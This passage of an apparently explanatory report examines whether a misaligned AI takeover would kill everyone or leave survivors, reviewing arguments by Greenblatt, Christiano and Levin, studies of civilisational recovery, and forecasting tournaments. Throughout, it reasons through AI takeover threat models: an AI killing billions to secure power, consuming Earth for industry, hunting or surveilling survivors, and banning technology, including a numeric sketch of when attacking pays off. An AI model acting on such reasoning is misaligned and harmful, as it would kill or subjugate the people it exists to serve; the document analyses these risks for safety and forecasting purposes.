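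A billionth of the reachable universe might be an entire galaxy, so an AI that mildly prefers a world with humans to one without them might still prefer having another galaxy to keeping humans alive. Greenblatt replies that such an AI would not count as caring enough to give up a billionth of its resources. He has in mind an AI that respects what existing beings want and would give up a small share of its resources for them, however much it had. This answers the objection by specifying the kind of concern people need, but it is harder to assume that an AI would have that kind.

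Even an AI that cared enough about people to keep them alive might not keep them as they are. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans who love nature would still change it if they could. They might get rid of mosquitoes that kill children, or at least anaesthetise animals that larvae are eating alive. An AI that liked humans would probably want to make its own improvements to them. It might also interpret "people getting what they want" in a disastrous way, such as granting every wish until somebody wished for humanity to be destroyed. Or it might enforce the moral values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.

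Christiano thinks this makes kindness sound much stranger than it is. If you were trying to help some creatures and they hated your plan, you would try another plan. Most people would notice that the creatures did not want to die, so they would not kill them. This requires some respect for what others say they want, but not a complete theory of what is good for them.

Others in the discussion doubt that such respect would last. If an AI thought about its values for long enough, it might see no reason to favour the people who happened to exist over some improved version of them. Another reader asks why a slightly kind AI couldn't also be slightly cruel, and enjoy having power over people or watching its enemies suffer. Christiano considers that quite possible. He argues that if sparing people and killing them both take so few resources, small preferences in either direction will determine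 what happens, and nobody can predict the outcome from resources alone.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt turned these considerations into numbers in 2025, in what he called "pretty low-effort notes". If misaligned AIs take over, he puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. The expected share of people killed is therefore

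0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

or roughly half. He builds this up from his three causes of death, and a small wish to spare people protects them mainly from one.

| Cause of death | Would a small wish to spare people prevent it? | Greenblatt's guess, given takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Killing to seize or keep power | Probably not, though a strong wish might | 25% of people die on average; 5% chance of extinction |
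| Industrial expansion | Usually | 25% chance that a large share die, including a 15% chance of extinction |
| Wanting people dead or drastically altered | Probably not, though a strong wish might | 8% chance of many deaths, including a 4% chance of extinction |

The figures for killing to seize or keep power apply only if industry hasn't already caused extinction. The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, close to his total.

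For industrial expansion, he thinks it 85% likely that an AI has at least a small wish to keep people alive and, if it does, 20% likely that the wish isn't enough. That gives a chance of 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70%, that the wish saves people. He raises this slightly because some AIs might care much more, and others might not want to expand quickly.

This result depends heavily on the 85% estimate. One reader who liked the framework put it at no more than 10% to 15%, and gave only about 1% to an AI picking up concern for people in training. At 12% instead of 85%, the chance that people are safe from the AI's industry falls from about 70% to about 10%.

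The estimate also gives little information about how often a takeover would look like the survivor scenario. An average of 35% dead in the cases without extinction could mean that about a third of humanity dies in each of them, or that nearly everyone dies in a third of them and hardly anyone in the rest. At least 90% of people could die in at most about 39% of these cases, or about 29% of all takeovers, because a higher share would push the average above 35%.

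Greenblatt gave more direct figures in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He first put the chance that a takeover kills more than 99% of people at 50%, then later lowered it to 20% and gave a 40% chance that it kills more than half. The later figures imply a 20% chance that it kills between half and 99%. His notes give extinction alone a 25% chance, which is inconsistent with the 20% figure, but these are rough guesses he made on different occasions, and the difference means very little.

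### Is killing most people a narrow target?

Disagreeing with Greenblatt, Levin argued in 2026 that an AI would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He gives a 29% chance that humanity goes extinct or that a tiny number of people survive in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. Greenblatt's estimates assume that a takeover has happened, but Levin's do not.

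Levin expects that if people learned an AI's industry was about to boil the oceans, they would resist desperately, and either stop it or give it a reason to exterminate them. He thinks there are few situations in which an AI kills billions of people and the survivors are so little trouble that it lets them live.

He also thinks human defences tend to collapse all at once. Hospitals keep pandemic deaths down until there are too many patients, and then far more people die. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses. Against a superintelligence, armies, hospitals, power grids and factories would either hold long enough for people to defeat it, or fail and leave people with no protection.

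An AI that improved quickly might only briefly be able to kill half of humanity but no more. Similarly, people could not destroy a city in an instant before 1945, and within a few decades they could do it tens of thousands of times over. Levin compares this with fatal airliner accidents, of which he says roughly half kill everybody on board and only a few kill a share like 35% or 50%.

The comparison with airliners is weak. Passengers are all in one place and suffer the same impact, while humanity is spread over a planet. A nuclear famine could kill around 80% of people and still leave more than a billion alive. The overshoot argument also concerns an AI's ability to kill everyone and gives little evidence about its motive. Governments that could have destroyed thousands of cities have not done so since 1945.

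Levin's argument about resistance is harder to dismiss, at least as it applies before the attack. Afterwards, the survivors would have lost the armies and power grids that made resistance possible, so they might be much less of a threat to an AI. Levin also thinks the AI might be irrational or malicious, as present systems sometimes are, and kill everyone even if this greatly harmed the AI itself. But an irrational AI might just as easily stop halfway.

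He says that his figures come out to about 89% expected deaths given takeover. He does not show the calculation, but the following reconstruction gives the same answer. Suppose that "takeover" means the 29% and 8% groups together, that everyone dies in the first, and that half of people die on average in the second. Then

(0.29 × 1 + 0.08 × 0.5) ÷ (0.29 + 0.08) = 0.33 ÷ 0.37 ≈ 89%

If this is what he did, part of his disagreement with Greenblatt is about what counts as a "takeover". Greenblatt's definition includes cases in which AIs take all the power and kill almost nobody, and Levin's 63% group might include some of these. If they made up 29 of the 63 percentage points, counting them as takeovers would lower his figure to 0.33 ÷ 0.66, or 50%, almost exactly Greenblatt's estimate.

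Levin's middle group accounts for about 22% (8 ÷ 37) of takeovers in the same reconstruction. That share is small but not negligible, although it includes cases where only 2% of people die. He has no group for a world where 99.9% of people die and the other eight million are left alone to farm. He apparently expects an AI that kills so many people either to kill the rest or to keep them under its control.

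### Reasons to stop

An AI that killed billions of people because they threatened it would need some reason not to kill the rest. It might decide that finding them was not worth the effort. The first few billion victims would be people who live in cities or depend on them, but the last few million people would be scattered over mountains, islands and forests, so each further killing would take more effort and remove less danger. In the first years, when the AI had few robots and many repairs to do, this could easily be reason enough to leave them alive.

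The effort of finding survivors becomes a less convincing reason for an AI to leave them alive as the AI grows. Christiano argues that sparing people would take very little of an AI's resources, but if leaving them alone uses a billionth of those resources, hunting them down might not use much more. The effort of the search can therefore explain a pause, but after a few decades of growth, even a very slight preference for getting rid of people would be enough for the AI to go back and kill the rest.

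Haste could also lead an AI to leave survivors. If it attacked because a rival AI was months from completion, it would need to destroy the rival's data centres and kill or scatter the people who could rebuild them, but it would gain nothing by hunting down everyone else. However, Greenblatt notes that weaker AIs are likely to kill more people because they can't be sure of winning any other way. An AI in a hurry would often be one of these weaker AIs.

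But once the rival was gone, the AI would no longer need to hurry. If the rival survived, both AIs would be in the kind of war that Christiano thinks is most likely to kill humanity. They would need factories quickly, and Earth would be the quickest place to build them. The survivors would be in the way again, even if neither AI was hostile to them.

People who tell the asteroid story usually rely on indifference. The AI leaves and then has no reason to think about the Earth. Soares and Yudkowsky's arguments fit this version best, because an AI that doesn't care about people won't give up anything for them. It could also leave the Earth and still want the Sun. *On Eating the Sun* observes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. Since the energy locked up in mass limits how much any computer can do, an AI that wanted as much computing as possible would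 have nowhere better to go before Proxima Centauri, 4.25 light-years away.

An AI that stayed in the asteroid belt would do the Earth little harm, because its solar panels would catch only light that had already passed the Earth's orbit. But it couldn't collect much of the Sun's energy there. At 275 grams per square metre, the entire belt would make enough panels to cover only about 0.4% of a sphere at that distance. A sphere closer to the Sun would need much less material, and about 3.5% of Mercury's mass would be enough to surround the Sun completely at Mercury's distance. The Earth would then be dark, and crops can't grow on the infrared heat the panels would give off.

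That could happen quite soon. If a 100-tonne factory on Mercury could turn all of its mass into panels, it would need about 57 years if it doubled its mass every year, or about 113 if it doubled every two years. An AI that left the Earth and was indifferent to the survivors would therefore spare them only if it wanted little energy. If it had a reason to leave a gap in the panels for the Earth, it wouldn't be indifferent.

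Deliberate preservation better explains the whole scenario. An AI could kill billions of people and then protect the rest because sparing people would require far fewer resources after the attack. Suppose that an AI is willing to give up a millionth of its resources to keep people alive. Before the attack, it estimates that leaving them alone carries a 1% chance of losing everything. That expected loss is 10,000 times more than it is willing to accept, so it attacks. Afterwards, the survivors can't threaten it, and sparing them takes perhaps a billionth of its resources. This is a thousandth of what it is willing to give up, so the same values now lead it to spare them.

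The numbers are invented, but they match Greenblatt's view that a small wish to spare people would not stop an AI from killing for power, though it would usually prevent deaths from industry. The same reasoning explains why the attack would be so large. If a peaceful plan were just as likely to succeed, even a tiny concern for people would make the AI choose it. So killing people must noticeably improve its chances, which means they must still be dangerous to it.

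Alexey Turchin's scenario could happen only during a limited period. An AI that already had robots all over the world could probably win without killing billions of people, while an AI with no robots would stop working once the people who repaired it were dead. The AI in his scenario has enough machines to survive the attack, but still has enough enemies to have a reason to attack.

The survivors might lose the Earth as they know it. Greenblatt thinks an AI with a very small wish to spare people might boil the oceans and put everyone in shelters, because that takes fewer resources than preserving the planet. He estimates that preserving the Earth would probably still take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, so an AI willing to give up a millionth could easily do this. Farmers and fishers could keep their way of life only if the AI were willing to use the extra resources.

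An AI that spared people would probably also watch them. Carl Shulman, who largely agrees with Christiano, argued in the exchange with Soares that an AI civilisation could assign several superintelligent police to every human using a trivial share of its resources. This weakens Soares's claim that killing people is easier than monitoring them, but it also means the survivors would live under constant surveillance. They could fish, farm and bring up their children as they liked, but the AI would probably intervene if anyone started building computers.

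## Could the survivors recover?

Studies of how humanity might recover from a near-total die-off nearly always assume that whatever caused it is over. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez studied whether the collapse of civilisation would soon lead to extinction. She considers a pandemic, a nuclear war, and a war fought with both nuclear and biological weapons, but no second catastrophe afterwards. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, reasons from past wars, earthquakes and plagues. Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide?*, compare how well different countries could withstand seven hazards, which range from volcanic eruptions to cyberattacks but don't include AI.

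Unlike the hazards in these studies, a superintelligence could search for survivors. The studies therefore describe something close to the survivors' best case, in which the AI is gone. Even then, recovery would depend heavily on how many people survived.

### A few thousand people

A few thousand people would probably be enough to avoid serious inbreeding, as long as they could find one another. *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* cites simulations in which a group could last for many generations if it started with more than 98 people. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, a study of why Neanderthals died out, modelled populations of 50 to 5,000. When inbreeding was as harmful as it is in modern humans, only the population of 50 was at risk in nearly all its scenarios. Rodriguez puts the minimum at 100 to 1,000. She points out that today's ten million Ashkenazi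 Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, though they have high rates of some inherited diseases. *Mars Colonization* quotes a minimum of 5,000, but for a colony on another planet.

Survivors would have difficulty finding one another. If 8,000 people lived in groups of 100 spread evenly over the Earth's ice-free land, each group would have an area about the size of Alaska to itself. Hanson assumes 100 people could save humanity if they lived close together, but that it might take many thousands if they were scattered and couldn't travel. Groups might also avoid each other for fear of violence or infection, which is one of Rodriguez's main worries.

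Food would be plentiful at first, because the world's tins and grain would spoil before a few thousand people could finish them. That would give the survivors years to learn to farm, hunt or fish. But Hanson doubts that 100 people could support even a farming society, and expects them to start again as hunter-gatherers. Small groups also tend to lose skills, because most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher and only a large population regularly produces a few who are better.

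Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. She tests her intuitions with a simple formula. If there are n groups, and each has an independent probability p of dying out, then

chance that every group dies out = pⁿ

If 80 groups of 100 people each have a 90% chance of failing, independently of one another, the chance of extinction is only 0.02%. If each group's chance of failing is 99%, the chance of extinction rises to 45%. Her pessimism about 8,000 people therefore makes sense only if almost every small group would fail, or if the same troubles would hit many of them at once.

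### A few million people

With eight million survivors, the same formula gives a much lower chance of extinction. If they lived in 800 groups of 10,000 and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that every group would die out would be about 1 in 3,000. Droughts and local outbreaks of disease could destroy many groups, but they would rarely strike every continent at once. Natural disasters killed just under 0.2% of the world's population in 1931, their deadliest year in the last century.

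Rodriguez estimates that the Earth could feed about 10 million hunter-gatherers, although a commenter notes that one of her sources gives 100 million. Few survivors would need to live that way. Between one and two billion people are subsistence farmers today, so even if only one person in a thousand survived, at random, one to two million survivors would already know how to grow their own food. Another commenter thinks European farming before the industrial revolution is a better comparison than hunting and gathering, since the survivors would have potatoes, ploughs and huge amounts of scrap metal.

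City dwellers would have more trouble. Over a hundred members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where Inuit had lived for generations, because they didn't know how to hunt there. Rodriguez checked a popular survival handbook for the facts that would have saved such expeditions and found nearly all of them. Survivors who read how to find a seal's breathing hole would still need practice to catch the seal, but leftover knives, matches and tarpaulins would help while they learned.

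More advanced skills might disappear. People mostly forgot how to make concrete after the Romans and did not relearn it until 1824, even though the Pantheon was still standing. Books should make such losses less common. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and some 80,000 are in countries with very dry regions where paper could last for centuries. But nobody learns surgery from a book alone. One commenter thinks fear of disease could stop people from cooperating in groups larger than about a hundred, in which case few places could train a surgeon.

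### Several hundred million people

Several hundred million survivors would have enough genetic diversity, and many more doctors and engineers than a smaller group. Their immediate problem would be food, because so many people would soon use up what was left. For a nuclear war that leaves 800 million people alive in a darkened world, Rodriguez expects food stores to last between about a year and a decade. She thinks hunger and fighting would then reduce the population to between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions. Hanson's illustrative model assumes that one person in fifty survives the collapse of society, which would leave 16 million of those 800 million.

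Rodriguez expects most of the fighting to stop once there is enough food for every survivor. Several readers found this too optimistic. People also fight for revenge and power, and two groups that both want peace may still fight because each fears the other is about to attack. These are good objections to her account of the violence, but they do less to weaken her conclusion about extinction. The Second World War killed about 75 million people, and it was fought with the full resources of industrial states. Hungry survivors would find it hard to kill ten times as many.

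How many survivors starve could depend on whether people can make food without much sunlight. David Denkenberger directs ALLFED, an organisation that works on feeding people after such disasters. He told Rodriguez that he does not expect humanity to fall below its minimum viable population even if something blocked much of the sunlight, though a comment apparently by him adds that the chance of extinction isn't negligible. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* finds that low-cost foods made with existing technology could provide an adequate diet in a nuclear winter, without life-threatening deficiencies. This would require preparation and a rapid increase in production. Jehn and colleagues mention that people could convert paper mills and breweries to make food. After an AI attack, those factories might be destroyed or under the AI's control.

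Some places could feed themselves by ordinary farming. A 2022 study by Boyd and Wilson found that five of 38 island nations could still produce at least 2,200 calories per person per day in the most severe nuclear winter usually modelled: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands. The journal version revised some of the figures, but the Jerusalem Post's report on it lists the same five countries. The original version estimated that Australia could feed 85 million people besides its own. New Zealand could feed about four million more, but only if its farms could switch from exports to feeding people at home. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* found that New Zealand's present output of frost-resistant crops alone would not be enough.

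Boyd and Wilson worry more about trade than food. New Zealand has closed its only oil refinery, imports all its refined fuel and moves nearly all its food by road. Without ships bringing diesel, tyres and spare parts, it could gradually fall back to eighteenth-century farming. They therefore reject Toby Ord's view that the country would probably keep most of its technology. Jehn and colleagues also find that Australia could withstand the widest range of catastrophes, but only if trade continued. An AI that destroyed the world's ports could therefore do lasting harm even to countries it did not attack.

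### How long would it take?

In a draft written in 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez estimated how long survivors would need to rebuild industrial civilisation if they were reduced to hunting and gathering. She published it more than two years later with a warning that parts were probably badly wrong.

She thinks farming would return within years in a suitable climate, because people in several parts of the world invented it separately after the last glacial period. Industry is harder to predict because the industrial revolution happened only once. She starts by guessing that a farming society takes about 10,000 years to industrialise, then adjusts for how the survivors' situation would differ from that of the first farmers.

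| Difference | Effect on the speed of recovery |
|---|---|
| Leftover goods, but fewer easily reached resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving books and knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplied together, these factors make recovery about 2.7 to 90 times faster, so it would take 100 to 3,700 years. If Britain was very lucky to industrialise when it did, her estimate rises to 1,000 to 33,000 years. Most of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, the factor she is least sure about. Without it, the range of 100 to 3,700 years becomes roughly 1,100 to 18,000.

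She gives recovery a 97% to 99.99% chance, but counts only natural threats to the survivors, such as asteroids. She has since become less optimistic, mainly because severe global warming could make farming difficult for thousands of years. She is less worried about fuel. In 2018, a single American surface mine produced twice as much coal as all of Britain did in 1850.

Public forecasters are less confident. In March 2024, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 69% chance that the world population would exceed one billion by the year 3000 if it fell below 400 million before 2100. They expected regrowth from below 100 million to one billion to take 1,381 years, compared with around 2,300 years the first time. These forecasts may have changed since then. They are also weak evidence, because none of the forecasters will live to find out whether they were right.

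### If the cause is still there

The calculation with separate groups breaks down if something can destroy all of them. Let q be the probability that the AI comes back and kills everyone. The chance of extinction is then

q + (1 − q) × pⁿ

For the 800 groups of 10,000 people, pⁿ is about 0.03%. If q is 10%, the chance of extinction is just over 10%, and it would still be 10% if there were a million groups. Being scattered protects people from droughts and epidemics, but not from an AI with enough drones to reach every group. One of Rodriguez's readers thinks most of the extinction risk from future wars comes from arsenals that include billions of such drones, which could also kill people in bunkers.

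The same problem affects refuges. *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) recommends refuges that are isolated, self-sufficient and independent of the Earth's surface, so they might be underground or in space. Hanson imagines secret rooms deep in a mine, with supplies and a way to keep looters out. He would fill them with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, who could take turns so that their skills stayed fresh. *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) considers whole countries that could close their borders.

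A mine could hide people from looters, but a superintelligence could search construction and delivery records and check satellite images for warm air coming out of the ground. It could also read the published lists of the best islands for surviving a catastrophe. A refuge in space might be closer to the AI's factories than people on Earth are. Refuges would do little against an AI that had decades to search, but they could still save lives during the attack, especially from disease, and could be very valuable if the AI then broke down.

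Hanson models survival of a disaster in two ways. In the first, people vary greatly in their ability to survive, because of where they live or what they have stored. A disaster could then leave a population just above or below the minimum needed to survive, so a refuge could save humanity. In the second, survival depends almost entirely on how strong the disaster is, so either many people live or everyone dies, and Hanson sees little point in refuges. An epidemic resembles the first model, while an AI trying to find everyone resembles the second.

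Even an AI that left might make recovery harder. Survivors could salvage its abandoned robots and solar panels, but the robots could also go on guarding a mine that people needed. Decades of its industry might have used up the coal and ores closest to the surface. Rodriguez's finding that there is enough fuel depends on nobody having taken it in the meantime.

The AI could also forbid people from developing advanced technology. Rodriguez doubts that survivors who blamed technology for the catastrophe would reject it forever, because every group would have to agree, and forcing them to would take advanced weapons and surveillance. The AI would have both, so it could enforce a ban. If it banned computers but allowed tractors and antibiotics, people could live long and comfortable lives but never regain the level of technology they had in 2026. A harsher ban on electricity or large cities would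 stop recovery at a much earlier stage.

Without a ban, the survivors' descendants might build another superintelligence. They would know it was possible, and some might want one for protection. It could kill them if it were also misaligned, and even if it obeyed them, it would still face a rival that had been growing for centuries. The first AI would have an obvious reason to stop the project early, and might not be careful to spare people who weren't involved.

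### Two endings for forty million people

Suppose 40 million people, about the population of Canada, survive the attack and the years of famine that follow, and the AI's last machines then leave Earth. The human population grows by 1% a year, half as fast as it did in the 1960s. The AI's industry starts as a 100-tonne factory in the asteroid belt and doubles in mass every two years.

The AI might leave the Earth alone forever without blocking its sunlight, or it might tolerate people only until it wants the planet's material. If its industry kept doubling at the same rate, it would reach the mass of the entire asteroid belt after 109 years. Using the Moon, Mercury and Mars as well would delay its need for the Earth by only about another 17 years. An actual industry would slow down as it ran short of energy and had to take planets apart, so 126 years is an early date rather than a forecast.

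| Years after the AI leaves | Earth left alone | Earth tolerated until its material is wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66 million people | 66 million people |
| 126 | 140 million people | 140 million people, and the machines return |
| 535 | 8.2 billion people | Nobody |

In the fiftieth year, the survivors would have the same schools, farms and repaired power stations in both worlds. Nothing they did on Earth would show which world they lived in. Even with good telescopes, they might see only that the asteroid belt was getting dimmer.

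The growth rate affects how many people are alive when the machines return, but not what happens to them. Hanson estimates that farming populations used to double about every thousand years. At that rate, there would be only 44 million people after 126 years, and the undisturbed Earth would take about 7,700 years to reach 8.2 billion people.

### Recovery without the stars

If the AI returns for the Earth's material and kills everyone, the outcome is an existential catastrophe. People disagree about whether it would also be one if the AI left the Earth alone. Eight billion people might again have hospitals, universities and governments of their own choosing. But everything beyond the Earth would belong to the AI, including nearly all of the Sun's light and any other stars it reached first.

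A reader of Rodriguez's study uses "unrecoverable dystopia" for any future in which humanity regains industrial civilisation but ends up with substantially less than it could have had. The term covers even a pleasant future on one planet if humanity could otherwise have settled the galaxy.

The case against calling it an existential catastrophe is that an enormous amount would still be possible on Earth. If eight billion people at a time lived for 80 years each, and the planet stayed habitable for another billion years, about 10¹⁷ people could live on it, roughly a million times as many as have ever lived. Someone who thinks people lose nothing by never being born would see a terrible massacre followed by a good recovery. Others may doubt that humans would have reached other stars even without the AI, in which case the AI would not have deprived them of those stars.

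Parfit held that extinction would be far worse than the deaths of 99% of people, and 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* gives this view as a reason to study recovery. The view supports part of both positions. Concern for future people makes an Earth with a billion years of future generations vastly better than extinction, but it also makes the loss of every other planet enormous. Whether the label fits depends on whether "what humanity could have achieved" includes those planets, and on whether anything the AI does there is valuable in its own right.

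Hanson thinks it matters little on a cosmic scale whether humanity takes one thousand or one hundred thousand years to recover. That is reasonable after an earthquake or a plague, because the survivors' descendants could still use the rest of the solar system. After an AI takeover, even if humanity recovered in 535 years, the AI could have used up the asteroid belt four centuries earlier.

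## How do forecasts count an outcome with survivors?

If an AI kills most people, but Earth's population later recovers to eight billion while the AI owns the rest of the solar system, a forecasting question about human extinction will resolve as "no". Questions about AI takeover and mass death will resolve as "yes". Two forecasters who imagine the same future could therefore report very different probabilities if they answer different questions.

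### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other threats. The rest were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and argued with teammates. The institute gave prizes for good explanations, hoping that people with strong arguments would win the others over, but the experts and superforecasters hardly persuaded each other.

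The Forecasting Research Institute defined an AI catastrophe as AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive. The institute and Rose Hadshar published the median answers of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

| Group and outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
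| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Both thresholds are extreme. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that perhaps nothing in recorded history has killed 10% of humanity in five years. The Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20%, but over several decades. At today's population, the catastrophe threshold is 820 million deaths and the extinction threshold is nearly 8.2 billion. Any death toll between the two leaves survivors, who could number seven billion or six thousand.

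The medians suggest that forecasters expect most AI catastrophes to leave survivors. For 2100, the experts' probability of extinction is a quarter of their probability of catastrophe. For superforecasters, the share is 18% for 2100, but only 1% for 2030 and 4% for 2050. The increase makes sense if early AI systems could help start a disaster but only later ones could hunt down the survivors. Superforecasters also gave a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.074% chance of extinction from nuclear weapons, a share of just under 2%. Astral Codex Ten suggests that forecasters may have rated AI the most likely cause of extinction because it can deliberately look for survivors.

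The difference between two medians can be very far from the median difference, as an example with three invented experts shows. So subtracting 3% from 12% does not establish that the experts gave a 9% chance to a catastrophe with survivors.

| Expert | Catastrophe | Extinction | Catastrophe without extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5% | 3% | 0.5% |
| B | 12% | 11.5% | 0.5% |
| C | 40% | 1% | 39% |
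| Median | 12% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Average | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

In this example, the medians for catastrophe and extinction match the real ones, but the median expert gives a catastrophe with survivors only a 0.5% chance. Subtracting averages is safe if the same people answered both questions, but one person who answers 99% can raise a small group's average a lot. An older survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom put the chance that superintelligent AI would kill a billion people by 2100 at 5%, and the chance that it would cause human extinction was also 5%. Subtracting one from the other would give the implausible result that there is no chance of an AI killing a billion people without causing extinction.

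Even a correct subtraction would not give the probability of the survivor scenario, because the result would include catastrophes that kill 11% of people and leave most governments functioning.

### Why extinction seemed so unlikely

Many participants thought killing nearly everyone would be extremely hard. One team noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that about ten thousand people live in uncontacted groups that don't depend on the outside world. Another argued that an AI would see only some humans as rivals and would have no more reason to exterminate villagers in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate raccoons. A third asked why an AI would confine itself to the Earth when space has far more resources. Anyone who believed these arguments could forecast a lower chance of extinction and still expect an AI to kill billions.

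Other participants replied that an AI could invent weapons nobody has thought of, or kill people as a side effect. One team imagined an AI that removes oxygen from the air to stop metal from rusting, which would kill even people living in the Sahara.

The exact rules and the deadline also made a difference. One team wrote that a single isolated tribe would be enough for humanity to survive the worst possible bioweapon. But if the tribe had 3,000 members and everyone else died, the question would resolve as extinction. Someone who expected an AI to kill most people in 2090 and the rest in 2130 should have given a high probability of catastrophe by 2100 and a low probability of extinction by then.

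Participants also disagreed about how soon AI would be powerful enough to do any of this. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked them to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, given such AI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, given such AI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

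The starting figures differ from the tournament's because not everyone answered the survey. The superforecasters were optimistic partly because they doubted such AI would arrive by 2070, since their forecast more than quadruples when they assume it does. Extending the deadline by a century triples their forecast from there, which suggests that many of them thought extinction would be slow. The experts' forecast hardly rises with the later deadline, which is consistent with a belief that an AI able to kill everyone would do it soon.

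### Extinction, or a million years of collapse

The institute brought a smaller group together in April and May 2023 for an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes 11 "skeptics", mostly superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, mostly researchers who worked on AI safety or knew a lot about AI. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

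The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Extinction counted, and so did an "unrecoverable collapse", which meant that one of two conditions began before 2100 and lasted for at least a million years without a break:

- the human population stayed below 1 million, or
- the world's yearly output stayed below $1 trillion in 2022 dollars, about 1% of what it was that year.

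By the end, the skeptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Three of the six people who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had taken AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another thought an AI takeover without an existential catastrophe was more likely than before, which lowers the forecast even though AI would still be in control.

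The researchers also asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of people within five years, which is much closer to the survivor scenario. The skeptics' median was 1%, about eight times the probability they gave existential catastrophe. The concerned group's median was 32%, only 1.6 times their figure for existential catastrophe. Survivors therefore explain some of the disagreement, but the groups' medians for mass death still differed by a factor of 32. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the dispute is about more than whether a few people would survive.

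The two groups disagreed partly about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and added outcomes such as a misaligned AI halving the population or making people miserable, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. Quoting only the skeptics' 0.12% leaves out the much higher chance they gave to AI eventually doing severe harm.

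The definition of existential catastrophe excludes most futures in which an AI rules over a living humanity. A commenter on the EA Forum estimated that it covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe they expected from AI takeover. In one of the commenter's examples, AIs kill billions of people while seizing power, then let the rest have a billionth or a trillionth of all resources. The AIs' industry quickly raises world output, and the human population never falls below a million. In another, fewer than a million people survive, but the AIs freeze some of the dead and later restore the population. In other examples, AIs gain power peacefully by working, trading and obeying the law.

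Multiplying the concerned group's 20% by four would be a mistake, because the commenter thinks AIs would usually keep a fair number of people alive and the concerned participants apparently did not think so. Their forecast for the death of most people was not much higher than their forecast for existential catastrophe.

The researchers replied that they had wanted a definition closer to Toby Ord's, but struggled to write rules for deciding whether humanity had lost its long-term potential. Their concerned advisers thought extinction and collapse would cover enough. The commenter suggested asking whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture people if they wanted to. In the survivor scenario, the AIs could do this even if people live freely from day to day.

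### Newer numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which it introduced in *Introducing LEAP*. One round of questions, described in its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts see a 0.3% chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2030, rising to 2% by 2050.

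If those figures use the 10% threshold, as they seem to, they are lower than the 0.35% and 5% that the tournament's experts gave in 2022. The two groups of experts are different people, so the lower figures don't mean that experts have become less worried. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of its superforecasters.

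Estimates of takeover tend to be higher than estimates of mass death. According to a comment under *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 13 forecasters from a group called Samotsvety gave misaligned AI takeover by 2100 a 25% chance, provided no other catastrophe came first. Superforecasters in the XPT tournament gave AI catastrophe a 2.13% chance. Part of the gap may come from takeovers in which few people die, and part from Samotsvety's forecasters being more worried.

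Surveys of researchers often combine extinction with outcomes that leave survivors. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* discusses a December 2024 survey that asked about "extinction or extreme disempowerment". The median answer was 10%, a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less, and another quarter said 25% or more. A researcher who answered 25% could have been thinking of everyone dying, or of an AI running the world without killing anyone. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey want to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. This shows how many are worried enough to want a change, but they could want one because of a 1% risk or a 50% risk.

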